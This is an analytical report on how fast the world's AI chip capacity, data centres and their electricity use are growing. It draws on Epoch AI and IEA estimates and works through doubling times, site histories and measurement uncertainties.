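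Epoch AI's published estimate for those months is slightly lower, at 201,000 chips (90% interval 172,000 to 235,000), partly because it deducts some revenue for software and cloud services. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they added 508,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 434,000 to 593,000. Intervals for other companies' chips are often wider, typically a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

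Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a direct check on Epoch AI's model. He said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100-equivalents, Huang's figures total about 8% more than the model's. The gap would be smaller if Nvidia sold many B100s, a weaker Blackwell that Epoch AI counts as a B200. The newest chips also make up more of the capacity in Huang's figures, so Nvidia's output may have grown slightly faster than the model suggests.

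Epoch AI relies more on inference for the other designers because companies disclose less. The table draws on its current methodology and on an earlier version, *Data on AI Chip Sales* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025).

| Designer | Main company disclosures | What Epoch AI infers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Computing revenue each quarter; Hopper and Blackwell shipments to October 2025 | Revenue by chip model; prices |
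| Google | None on TPU numbers, but Broadcom reports its AI revenue and says 65–70% comes from custom chips | Google's share of that revenue; prices, from production costs plus Broadcom's margin |
| Amazon | Some volumes for its Trainium2 chip | Total numbers and timing, using known data centres and analysts' estimates |
| AMD | AI chip revenue of over $5 billion in 2024 | Revenue in most quarters; prices; the mix of models |
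| Huawei | None that Epoch AI uses | Numbers, from analysts' estimates |
| Cambricon (China) | Units produced and sold in 2025 | Sales of its main AI chips |

Epoch AI is least confident about its estimate for Amazon. It originally counted about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses built for Anthropic, assumed that these were about half of the total, and arrived at 2–3 million by the end of 2025. The difference between the two ends of that range is only about 3% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses the higher figure, which comes to 530,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's capacity, so an error in the prices used for its chips would matter more than the uncertainty about Amazon or Huawei.

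The database leaves out chips from any other designer, including those that Broadcom supplies to Meta and OpenAI. It also omits sales of Nvidia's gaming chips, which some people use for AI, and of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip. Coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google, and in 2024 or later for the other designers it covers.

### Why the doubling time went from seven months to nine

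In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales of AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that these sales had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023. Neither estimate measures growth in the accumulated total.

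Most of the drop in the annual growth factor from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from the later starting date. Fitting a constant growth rate to the January estimates from the first quarter of 2024 onwards, without the unfinished last quarter, gives a factor of 2.7, so starting later accounts for about 0.6 of the 0.8 drop. Newer quarters and revisions to the data explain the rest.

The starting date also affects which companies the data include, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these three accounted for about 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, so their addition makes growth since 2022 look faster than it was. Epoch AI had expected little effect because it put their share of chips at less than 10% at the time. The combined sales of Nvidia and Google, which avoid this problem, grew by a factor of 3.5 a year from 2022 and 2.9 a year from 2024,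 again a difference of 0.6.

An older Epoch AI estimate starts even earlier, in 2019, and gives growth by a factor of 2.3 a year, close to the latest figure. It covers only Nvidia and measures accumulated capacity. The rapid growth of 2023 now looks temporary, with more ordinary growth before and after it.

It isn't clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of a slowdown after 2024, but it wasn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The data ended with the quarter to July 2026, when Nvidia hadn't yet recorded any sales of Rubin systems. Those sales began the following quarter, so the next few estimates should help make this clearer.

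Computing capacity has grown faster than spending largely because chips have improved. According to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing performance bought by an average dollar of chip spending has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in capacity by 1.49 gives growth in chip spending of about 68% a year, a doubling every 16 months, which is close to the 15 months for capital spending. The 49% is well above the figure of about 25% for leading supercomputers since 2019, but it covers all chip purchases over a shorter period.

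Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Even if spending grew at a constant rate, computing capacity would therefore grow faster while buyers were switching to a new generation of chips than it would between generations.

### How the accumulated total responds when sales slow

Adding up the January estimates gives 4.4-fold growth in accumulated computing capacity in 2024, though this is somewhat too high because the data for earlier years omit some chip designers. Accumulated capacity grew 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025, so the January estimate of 3.3 was about right for accumulated capacity at the time, but only by coincidence. Growth then fell to 2.6-fold in the year to June 2026.

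Growth in total capacity keeps slowing after sales growth has settled at a lower rate, because the total still includes chips sold during the earlier surge. In the made-up example below, sales have grown sixfold a year for a long time, then grow 2.5-fold a year from year 2. The last two columns assume that owners retire every chip after three years, the short end of the three to six years that Epoch AI considers likely. All quantities are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

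| Year | Sold in the year | Growth factor | Total ever sold | Growth factor | Total after retirements | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.0 | 120 | 6.0 | 119 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 600 | 6.0 | 720 | 6.0 | 717 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 2.5 | 2,220 | 3.1 | 2,200 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3,750 | 2.5 | 5,970 | 2.7 | 5,850 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 9,375 | 2.5 | 15,345 | 2.6 | 14,625 | 2.5 |

In year 2, the doubling time for sales rises from 4.6 months to 9.1. The doubling time for total capacity ever sold rises more gradually, from 4.6 months to 7.4, then 8.4, then 8.8. An analyst who looked only at the total would see growth slowing for three years, although sales growth changed only once. The total's doubling time still adjusts fairly quickly, because at a growth factor of 2.5 about 60% of all capacity ever sold is less than a year old.

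Retiring old chips makes little difference to the total while sales grow this fast. By year 4 it has reduced the total by only 5%, because the scrapped chips date from years when sales were much lower. Retirement matters far more if sales stop growing. If sales stayed at 9,375 from year 4 onwards, the total would still grow by 27% in year 7 without retirement, but would stop growing with it, because new chips would only replace old ones.

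Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, and for now this causes only a small error. Chips sold before July 2023 were at least three years old by the middle of 2026, but the January estimates put them at only about 640,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of the total. Installation delays cause a larger error, because the database counts chips once they are delivered. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 probably made up more than a fifth of the total at the end of June. If it takes three months to get a chip running, the capacity in service at that point was probably more than a fifth lower than the total sold.

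### Peak speed and useful capacity

These totals count the H100 and H200 as the same chip because H100-equivalents don't measure memory, although the H200 has 141 GB and the H100 has 80 GB. Nvidia doesn't report their sales separately, so to estimate the memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips, Epoch AI had to model the switch from the H100 to the H200 using six public data points.

Memory matters most for inference (running a trained model), especially for AI agents that work through long tasks. An agent's record of a task, including documents, code and its own earlier steps, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). To avoid reprocessing this record at each step, the chips keep intermediate results in memory and read them back whenever the model produces more text. A chip with fast arithmetic but little memory can therefore serve only a few agents at once, and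 much of its computing power goes unused.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time. Each request in the standard workload has 262,000 tokens already stored in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The result depends on computing power, but also on the amount and speed of memory, the speed of the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic.

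*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) applied the index to all the chips sold so far. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, agent capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) and peak capacity by a factor of 2.6. Agent capacity therefore doubled in about five and a half months, and peak capacity in almost nine. Both growth factors describe the accumulated total, whereas the October estimate of 2.5 describes quarterly sales.

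The difference is mostly due to Blackwell. Per chip, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H200 but scores 8 times as high on the index. By the middle of 2026, Blackwell chips provided 50% of the world's peak capacity and 73% of its agent capacity, so an H100-equivalent of Blackwell could serve about 2.7 times as many requests as an H100-equivalent of other chips.

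Blackwell's share of peak capacity had been about 27% a year earlier, according to the January estimates. At a constant ratio of 2.7, the increase in Blackwell's share would have raised requests served per H100-equivalent by about 26%. The actual increase was 77%, so newer chips within each group must account for much of the increase. The B300 had largely replaced the B200 in new Blackwell sales, and Google's TPU v7, which barely existed in the middle of 2025, provided 14% of the world's agent capacity a year later.

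The index is based on a calculation that ignores how mature a chip's software is. iXBT reports that when Epoch AI tested the index, a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 handled only about half as much work as predicted. This wouldn't affect the growth rate if every chip fell short by the same proportion. But if software for new chips is less mature than software for old ones, the true growth in agent capacity was below 4.6. The 4.6 figure also applies to only one kind of work, and a workload with short prompts would benefit less from extra memory.

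Two other organisations test working systems instead, so their results include the effects of software. Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. SemiAnalysis has added coding-agent traffic to its benchmark, which runs on more than 1,000 chips. These tests could show whether the index ranks chips correctly, but neither estimates the world's total capacity.

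Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if sales grow only 3.3-fold. The next chip generation should also bring a smaller gain. Nvidia's Vera Rubin scores about 2.2 times as much as the GB300 on the index, whereas the GB300 scored 8 times as much as the H200.

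Most forecasts should be compared with the slower figure, because they use H100-equivalents. That figure may understate how much more work the chips can do. Forecasts of how many agents the world can run should use the index, but forecasts about training should keep using peak speed, which predicts training performance better than the index does.

### The latest total and who owns it

In January 2026, Epoch AI's database showed a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Data for the last months of 2025 were incomplete, and a later estimate put the end-of-2025 total at about 20 million.

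The figure of 33 million for mid-2026 combines two sets of estimates. The quarterly sales published in January add up to 12.6 million by June 2025, and the November analysis found 2.6-fold growth over the following year. As a check, if quarterly sales had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year from the third quarter of 2025, the total would have reached 35 million, only about 7% more. Extending the same trend by another quarter gives roughly 43–45 million by the end of September 2026.

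Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Combined with the world totals, these shares imply that the five companies' capacity grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year, compared with 2.9 for everyone else. A forecast that applies the hyperscalers' growth rate to the whole world would therefore be too high. Their share may have stopped rising since the end of 2025, because Nvidia's sales to other buyers have grown much faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

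The owners of AI computing capacity aren't always its users. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also thinks most of the world's AI computing capacity probably goes to users other than the leading AI developers.

Ownership is also concentrated geographically. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. If those shares held in mid-2026, the United States had about 24 million H100-equivalents and China about 3 million.

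## Data centres built and switched on

AI chips can be used only once they are installed in a building with enough power and cooling. Epoch AI tracks individual AI data centres, and at the end of November 2026 its database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

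The database's total is a poor measure of growth. It started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and now covers about 20 million if the 46% coverage estimate is right. The world total grew less than threefold, so most of this eightfold rise comes from sites that Epoch AI hadn't yet added a year ago. Dividing 15.7 GW by 46% gives roughly 34 GW for the IT power of all the world's AI chips, but the interval around the coverage estimate gives a range of 20 GW to 52 GW.

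### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Companies rarely publish the power of a working site, so researchers infer it from what they can see. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling units are the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

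**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at a Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and their modelled capacity is 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Epoch AI's model fits other cases less well. A cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. Some of that agreement comes from Epoch AI having tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably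 has between 710 and 1,400 MW.

Permits and company statements help narrow estimates of a site's power capacity. Diesel generators need an air-quality permit, which usually lists their number and the power each provides. Operators often install enough generators to back up the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have less backup. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

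To estimate computing capacity when the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Nvidia's B200 needs about 2.1 kW, which is the chip's 1,200 watts multiplied by 1.74 to cover that share. A building with 103 MW of IT power would therefore hold about 49,000 B200s, equal to roughly 125,000 H100s. For xAI's original Colossus site in September 2024, Epoch AI lists 100,000 H100-equivalents and 139 MW of IT power. At that ratio, the 103 MW building would provide about 74,000 H100-equivalents if it were filled with H100s, so a wrong guess about the chip generation can cause a larger error than the cooling model. To guess the generation, researchers look at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

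The method misses small or obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW, and works less well in countries that don't publish permits. It can also fail at large sites. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. The estimates for Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, one of the world's largest sites, depend instead on roofs, generators, permits and the efficiency of Amazon's chips.

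SemiAnalysis tracks about 5,000 facilities using similar evidence, plus property records and public-records requests, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). Its coverage is far wider, but it sells the data, so individual estimates are harder for outsiders to check.

### From cleared land to running chips in Abilene

The Abilene campus has eight buildings. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built them and leases them to Oracle, which owns the chips and runs them for OpenAI. The dates and capacities below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, with two exceptions. The date building work started comes from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and the date of the public announcement comes from the directory site Baxtel.

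| Date | Event | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing starts for the first two buildings | 0 | 0 |
| September 2024 | Crusoe starts putting up those buildings | 0 | 0 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces its Stargate project | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks of Nvidia chips | 0 | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 is running | 103 | 127,000 |
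| December 2025 | Building 2 | 206 | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 618 | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 (estimate) | 824 | 1,019,000 |

Work on the land began about eight months before the announcement, so counting from the announcement would make the project look much faster than it was. Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to operation, including three months at the end to fill it with chips.

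The site's power supply was also built in stages. The site had a substation from 2022, which its owners expanded to 200 MW in 2024, and Epoch AI judged this sufficient for the first two buildings. A second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, was unfinished in September 2025, nearly complete in January 2026 and complete by late July. Crusoe was also installing gas turbines on the site. Five were in place in September 2025, and the power plant looked finished by March 2026.

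An image can't show whether the servers inside a finished building are on, so researchers use indirect clues. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but there were fewer cars outside them than outside the first two, which suggested that crews were still bringing them into service. Oracle confirmed in April that only 200 MW was running. In September it told investors that it had delivered six buildings totalling 618 MW, matching Crusoe's earlier figure of 103 MW per building.

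Company statements also need checking. Crusoe said in September 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live. Cleanview counts this as 12 months of construction, faster than any other project it has measured. But images from that week still show trucks and building equipment at Building 2, so Epoch AI dates that building to December.

Abilene's capacity grew eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026, doubling about every four and a half months. It will now stop growing, because all eight buildings are in use. Growth at a single campus mostly reflects its construction schedule, so it can't be extrapolated.

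### How long a gigawatt takes

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. That range is mostly projected, because most of the sites hadn't reached 1 GW yet. Epoch AI named five that would probably do so in 2026.

A year later, they can be checked. The table shows each site's latest IT power multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4, the usual range for the ratio of facility to IT power. The estimates come from the site histories in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and the Abilene page, and from the current database.

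| Site | Start of land clearing | 1 GW expected | 1 GW reached | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25.5 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 15.5 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | – | March 2026 | not yet: 0.8–0.9 GW | – |
| Prometheus (Meta) | – | May 2026 | not yet: 0.8–0.9 GW | – |
| Abilene (Oracle) | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 |

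Three sites reached 1 GW two to four months late, and two hadn't reached it by the end of November. Epoch AI had described Fairwater Atlanta as a borderline case from the start. Colossus 2, in Memphis, was the quickest, but it started with an existing building and drew power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. It still took three and a half months longer than the 12 months its owner had projected.

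Much shorter build times usually cover a smaller site or only part of the work. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis note that the original Colossus was built in 122 days, but that site had only about 300 MW even after later expansion. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI observed land clearing there in February 2024 and dates the seven buildings to June 2025, 16 months later.

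The opening dates also rest on assumptions, so even a date given to the day can easily be a few months out. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, provided that the cooling and power equipment is in place by then. For a Stargate site elsewhere in Texas, it adds six months to the completion date in the state's filings.

### Growth of the largest single site

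According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months (90% confidence interval 8 to 13 months).

The power trend rests on six records:

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) |
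|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |

Three of the six points belong to the Amazon campus whose cooling the model can't assess, and in two of those the campus passed its own earlier record. When Epoch AI varied the six dates and power estimates within their likely errors, the annual growth factor ranged from 1.5 to 2.9, which means doubling times of 8 to 20 months. That range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the published interval, which measures only how closely the six points follow a line.

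Two new records have already shifted the trend line. New Carlisle regained the record in October with 1,037 MW. Within a few days in late November, the entry for Colossus 2 rose from 946 MW in one version of Epoch AI's database to 1,246 MW in the next. Refitting the trend with both records gives a doubling time of about 11 months.

For computing capacity, Epoch AI describes ten observations but lists only nine. Varying them within their likely errors gave growth factors from 2.3 to 5.1 a year, or doubling times from 5 to 10 months. One of the nine is no longer valid. In June, Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio appeared to have set a record of 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put it at only 536,000 in October. After this correction, the record still grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 1.475 million at Colossus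 2 in late November 2026.

Which data centre is largest depends on whether size is measured by power or computing capacity. Abilene has less power than New Carlisle, 824 MW compared with 1,037 MW, but about 25% more computing capacity because its Nvidia chips perform more computation per watt than the Amazon chips at New Carlisle.

The projects under construction suggest slower growth in power. Epoch AI found that including the projected records up to 2028 in the fit would slow the trend to a factor of 1.5 a year, a doubling every 20 months, but it treats this as weak evidence. The projection may also be too low because the database includes only sites where construction has started. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW less than 16 months after land clearing, so work may not yet have begun on the site that will hold the record in mid-2028.

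### Why the record has outpaced the total

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the largest site grew 3.7-fold, from 300,000 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents, while the combined capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide grew 2.6-fold. The largest site's share of the total therefore rose from about 2.4% to 3.4%. Because that share is so small, the largest site could outgrow the total for years before chip supply limited it, but local power supply and the owner's budget are likely to limit it sooner.

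In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. World capacity would still grow during such a pause as companies filled dozens of smaller sites.

Errors can also push a record upwards. The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high, and the risk of this grows as the database covers more sites. In a total, overestimates at some sites partly cancel underestimates at others.

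A broader measure comes from the IEA, which uses satellites to track what it calls "AI factories", advanced data centres designed specifically for AI. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. Exact tripling would mean:

**Doubling time = 18 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 11.4 months**

The annual growth factor would be 2.08. Since the IEA wrote "more than", the doubling time of 11.4 months is an upper limit. Growth of 3.5-fold would shorten it to 10 months. The category is fairly new and leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centres, so it may have grown faster than AI capacity as a whole. Still, the result fits the chip data. If computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the chips became 25% to 34% more efficient, the power they need would have grown 1.9-fold to 2.1-fold.

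### Promised and delivered capacity

In June 2026 Epoch AI published how much capacity it expected at each site and when. Seven large sites were due to add capacity between June and mid-November. The outcomes in the table come from the database as it stood at the end of November and from the latest site histories, including Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

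| Site | Projected in June 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 on 14 June | 769,000 by 17 July |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 on 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million on 1 July | 1.11 million on 15 June; 1.475 million in late November |
| Madison, Mississippi (Amazon) | 510,000 on 18 September | 214,000; now expects 514,000 in March 2028 |
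| Prometheus | 1.0 million on 1 October | 536,000 on 2 October; 770,000 in late November |
| Abilene | 1.0 million on 1 November | 1.02 million on 1 November |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (QTS) | 990,000 on 15 November | under 770,000 in late November |

The Cedar Rapids figure is an upper limit, inferred from the fact that the site is not among the five largest. Epoch AI projected that the seven sites together would grow from about 3.1 million H100-equivalents to 6.2 million. They reached at least 5.1 million, which is 82% of the expected total but only about 64% of the expected increase. If no part of Cedar Rapids has opened, the increase would have been little more than half of the projection without the unexpected second expansion of Colossus 2.

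Some smaller sites, however, exceeded their forecasts. A Google campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000 H100-equivalents in the June list and no further growth scheduled, but Epoch AI put it at 637,000 in November.

This test isn't fully independent, since the same organisation made the projections and judged the results. Two of the outcomes are also partly projections. The latest satellite images listed for New Carlisle and Abilene date from June and July, and Epoch AI estimated when Abilene's last two buildings would open from how long an earlier one had taken. Abilene appears to be on schedule, but a new image or company statement could change that.

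The June projection started from opening dates that already included several months of delay for those two buildings. In April, after Oracle revealed how little was running, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved their opening from July to November, and that of Buildings 3 and 4 from the start of April to late May. A lower figure doesn't always mean a delay, however. The same log removed about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Prometheus's planned capacity after an industry expert explained that some of its buildings weren't for AI.

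Expected dates for later phases have also moved back. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the second quarter of 2028. For Amazon's campus in Ridgeland, Mississippi, the June list showed an expansion to 630,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027, while Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* shows a somewhat larger one in the third quarter of 2028.

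Microsoft cited delays in third-party capacity in October 2026, when it moved about $5 billion of spending into 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. The delayed spending would correspond to about 0.13 GW if it covers complete data centres, or 0.4 GW if it covers only leased buildings that Microsoft will fill with its own chips. Either amount is small compared with the world total but large enough to matter for one company in a single quarter.

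Some planned data centres are taken over by another company rather than delayed. Baxtel records that Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and that Microsoft then leased the two extra buildings. Anyone tracking OpenAI's plans would count this as a cancellation, but total capacity doesn't fall if Microsoft fills the buildings. Local opposition can rule out new data centres more permanently. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has another Stargate project, has banned future ones.

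Announcements often give the size of a finished campus. DataCenterNews described New Carlisle as fully operational in October 2025 and gave its eventual power as 2.2 GW. At that time, seven of its 30 planned buildings were running, with about 0.4 GW of IT power. Four of the largest planned sites (Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana) should eventually have a combined 7.4 GW of IT power. They have about 2.7 GW so far, or 36%, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* forecasts that Hyperion will add nothing to that total until early 2028.

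If planned capacity doubles every nine months and every site opens four months late, operating capacity is always 27% below plan, but it still doubles every nine months. The doubling time lengthens only while the delays are growing.

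## Electricity used by data centres

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. At that rate consumption doubles in about four and a half years, while the computing capacity of AI chips has been doubling in nine months or less. The two rates are compatible because about two-thirds of the 485 TWh went to conventional data centres and newer AI chips need less power for each calculation. The world total is an estimate from a model of how many servers companies have bought and how heavily they use them, not a metered figure.

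### From chips to energy

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its data on large computing clusters, multiplies four numbers to get peak power. Multiplying the result by the average load and the hours in a year gives annual energy:

**Peak power = chip power rating × number of chips × server overhead × facility overhead**

**Annual energy = peak power × average load × 8,760 hours**

Server overhead covers the IT equipment around the chips, and facility overhead is the PUE ratio.

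A site with 400,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each rated at 1,200 watts, would need 480 MW for the chips alone. Multiplying by 1.74 for server overhead gives 835 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by 1.2 for facility overhead gives about 1 GW for the whole site. Over a year, the site would use 8.8 TWh at full power, 7.0 TWh at an average load of 80% and 4.4 TWh at 50%.

The average load is the hardest of these numbers to know from outside. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA report that contains the 2025 figures, model it server by server:

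**Average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation**

A server that draws 20% of its maximum power when idle and uses 35% of its computing resources on average would draw an average of 48% of its maximum power (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35). In the IEA's data for 2025, the average load also happens to be 48% for all data centres, and it is 52% for hyperscale sites.

The maximum in this formula is the most power a server draws in operation. This differs from the manufacturer's rating, especially for AI servers, so dividing load by rated power does not give utilisation. A momentary reading cannot replace an average either, because the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA.

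Epoch AI applies the peak-power formula to all the AI chips that the main designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. It multiplies each chip model's power rating by the number sold, adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover both server and facility overhead. This gives about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand.

That is a year-end figure, and many of the chips had arrived only months before. Growth in computing capacity and chip efficiency is consistent with the chips' power needs doubling during 2025. If so, the power needed was 15 GW at the start of the year and averaged 15 ÷ ln 2, or about 21.6 GW, over the year. The table uses a low load of 50%, which is close to the IEA's figures, and a high load of 80%, for chips that are busy most of the time.

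| | Peak power (GW) | Annual energy at 50% load (TWh) | Annual energy at 80% load (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | 1 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| All AI chips, calendar 2025 | 21.6 (average) | 95 | 152 |
| All AI chips, a full year at the end-2025 level | 30 | 131 | 210 |

On these assumptions, AI chips and their supporting equipment used between 20% and 31% of data-centre electricity in 2025. If chips start running three months after they are sold, their estimated electricity use for the year falls to 80–128 TWh.

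### The IEA's figures since 2023

Spencer and Singh give consumption by region and by type of data centre. Colocation sites rent space to other companies, and enterprise sites belong to companies that run their own servers. The growth rates and doubling times here are calculated from the rounded TWh figures.

| Electricity use (TWh) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time (months) |
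|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | **360** | **416** | **485** | **17%** | **54** |
| Hyperscale | 148 | 166 | 200 | 20% | 45 |
| Colocation and service providers | 112 | 144 | 170 | 18% | 50 |
| Enterprise | 100 | 106 | 115 | 8% | 102 |
| United States | 154 | 183 | 224 | 22% | 41 |
| China | 84 | 102 | 117 | 15% | 61 |
| Europe | 66 | 68 | 72 | 6% | 146 |

World growth was nearly as high in 2024, at 16%. Both rates were above the IEA's average of 12% a year for the five years to 2024, so the AI boom is visible in the total, but only as a moderate acceleration. The United States accounted for 41 of the 69 TWh added in 2025.

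According to the IEA, electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, a doubling time of 21 months. Spencer and Singh's IEA forecast is that these sites will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times the 2025 amount. They therefore used at most about 155 TWh in 2025 and, given the 50% growth, at most about 103 TWh in 2024.

If "more than three times" means as much as 3.5 times, AI-focused sites used 133 TWh in 2025 and 89 TWh in 2024. They therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the year's increase in data-centre electricity use, while use at all other data centres grew by only 5–8%.

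The category covers sites with large numbers of AI servers, so it isn't quite the same as electricity used for AI. It leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centres and includes the other equipment in AI-focused ones.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, still gives 17% for 2025, but press accounts of it differ on the growth in AI servers. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020. TRT Haber's Turkish account, *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, says that annual shipments have grown 18-fold. Only growth in the stock would directly affect electricity use.

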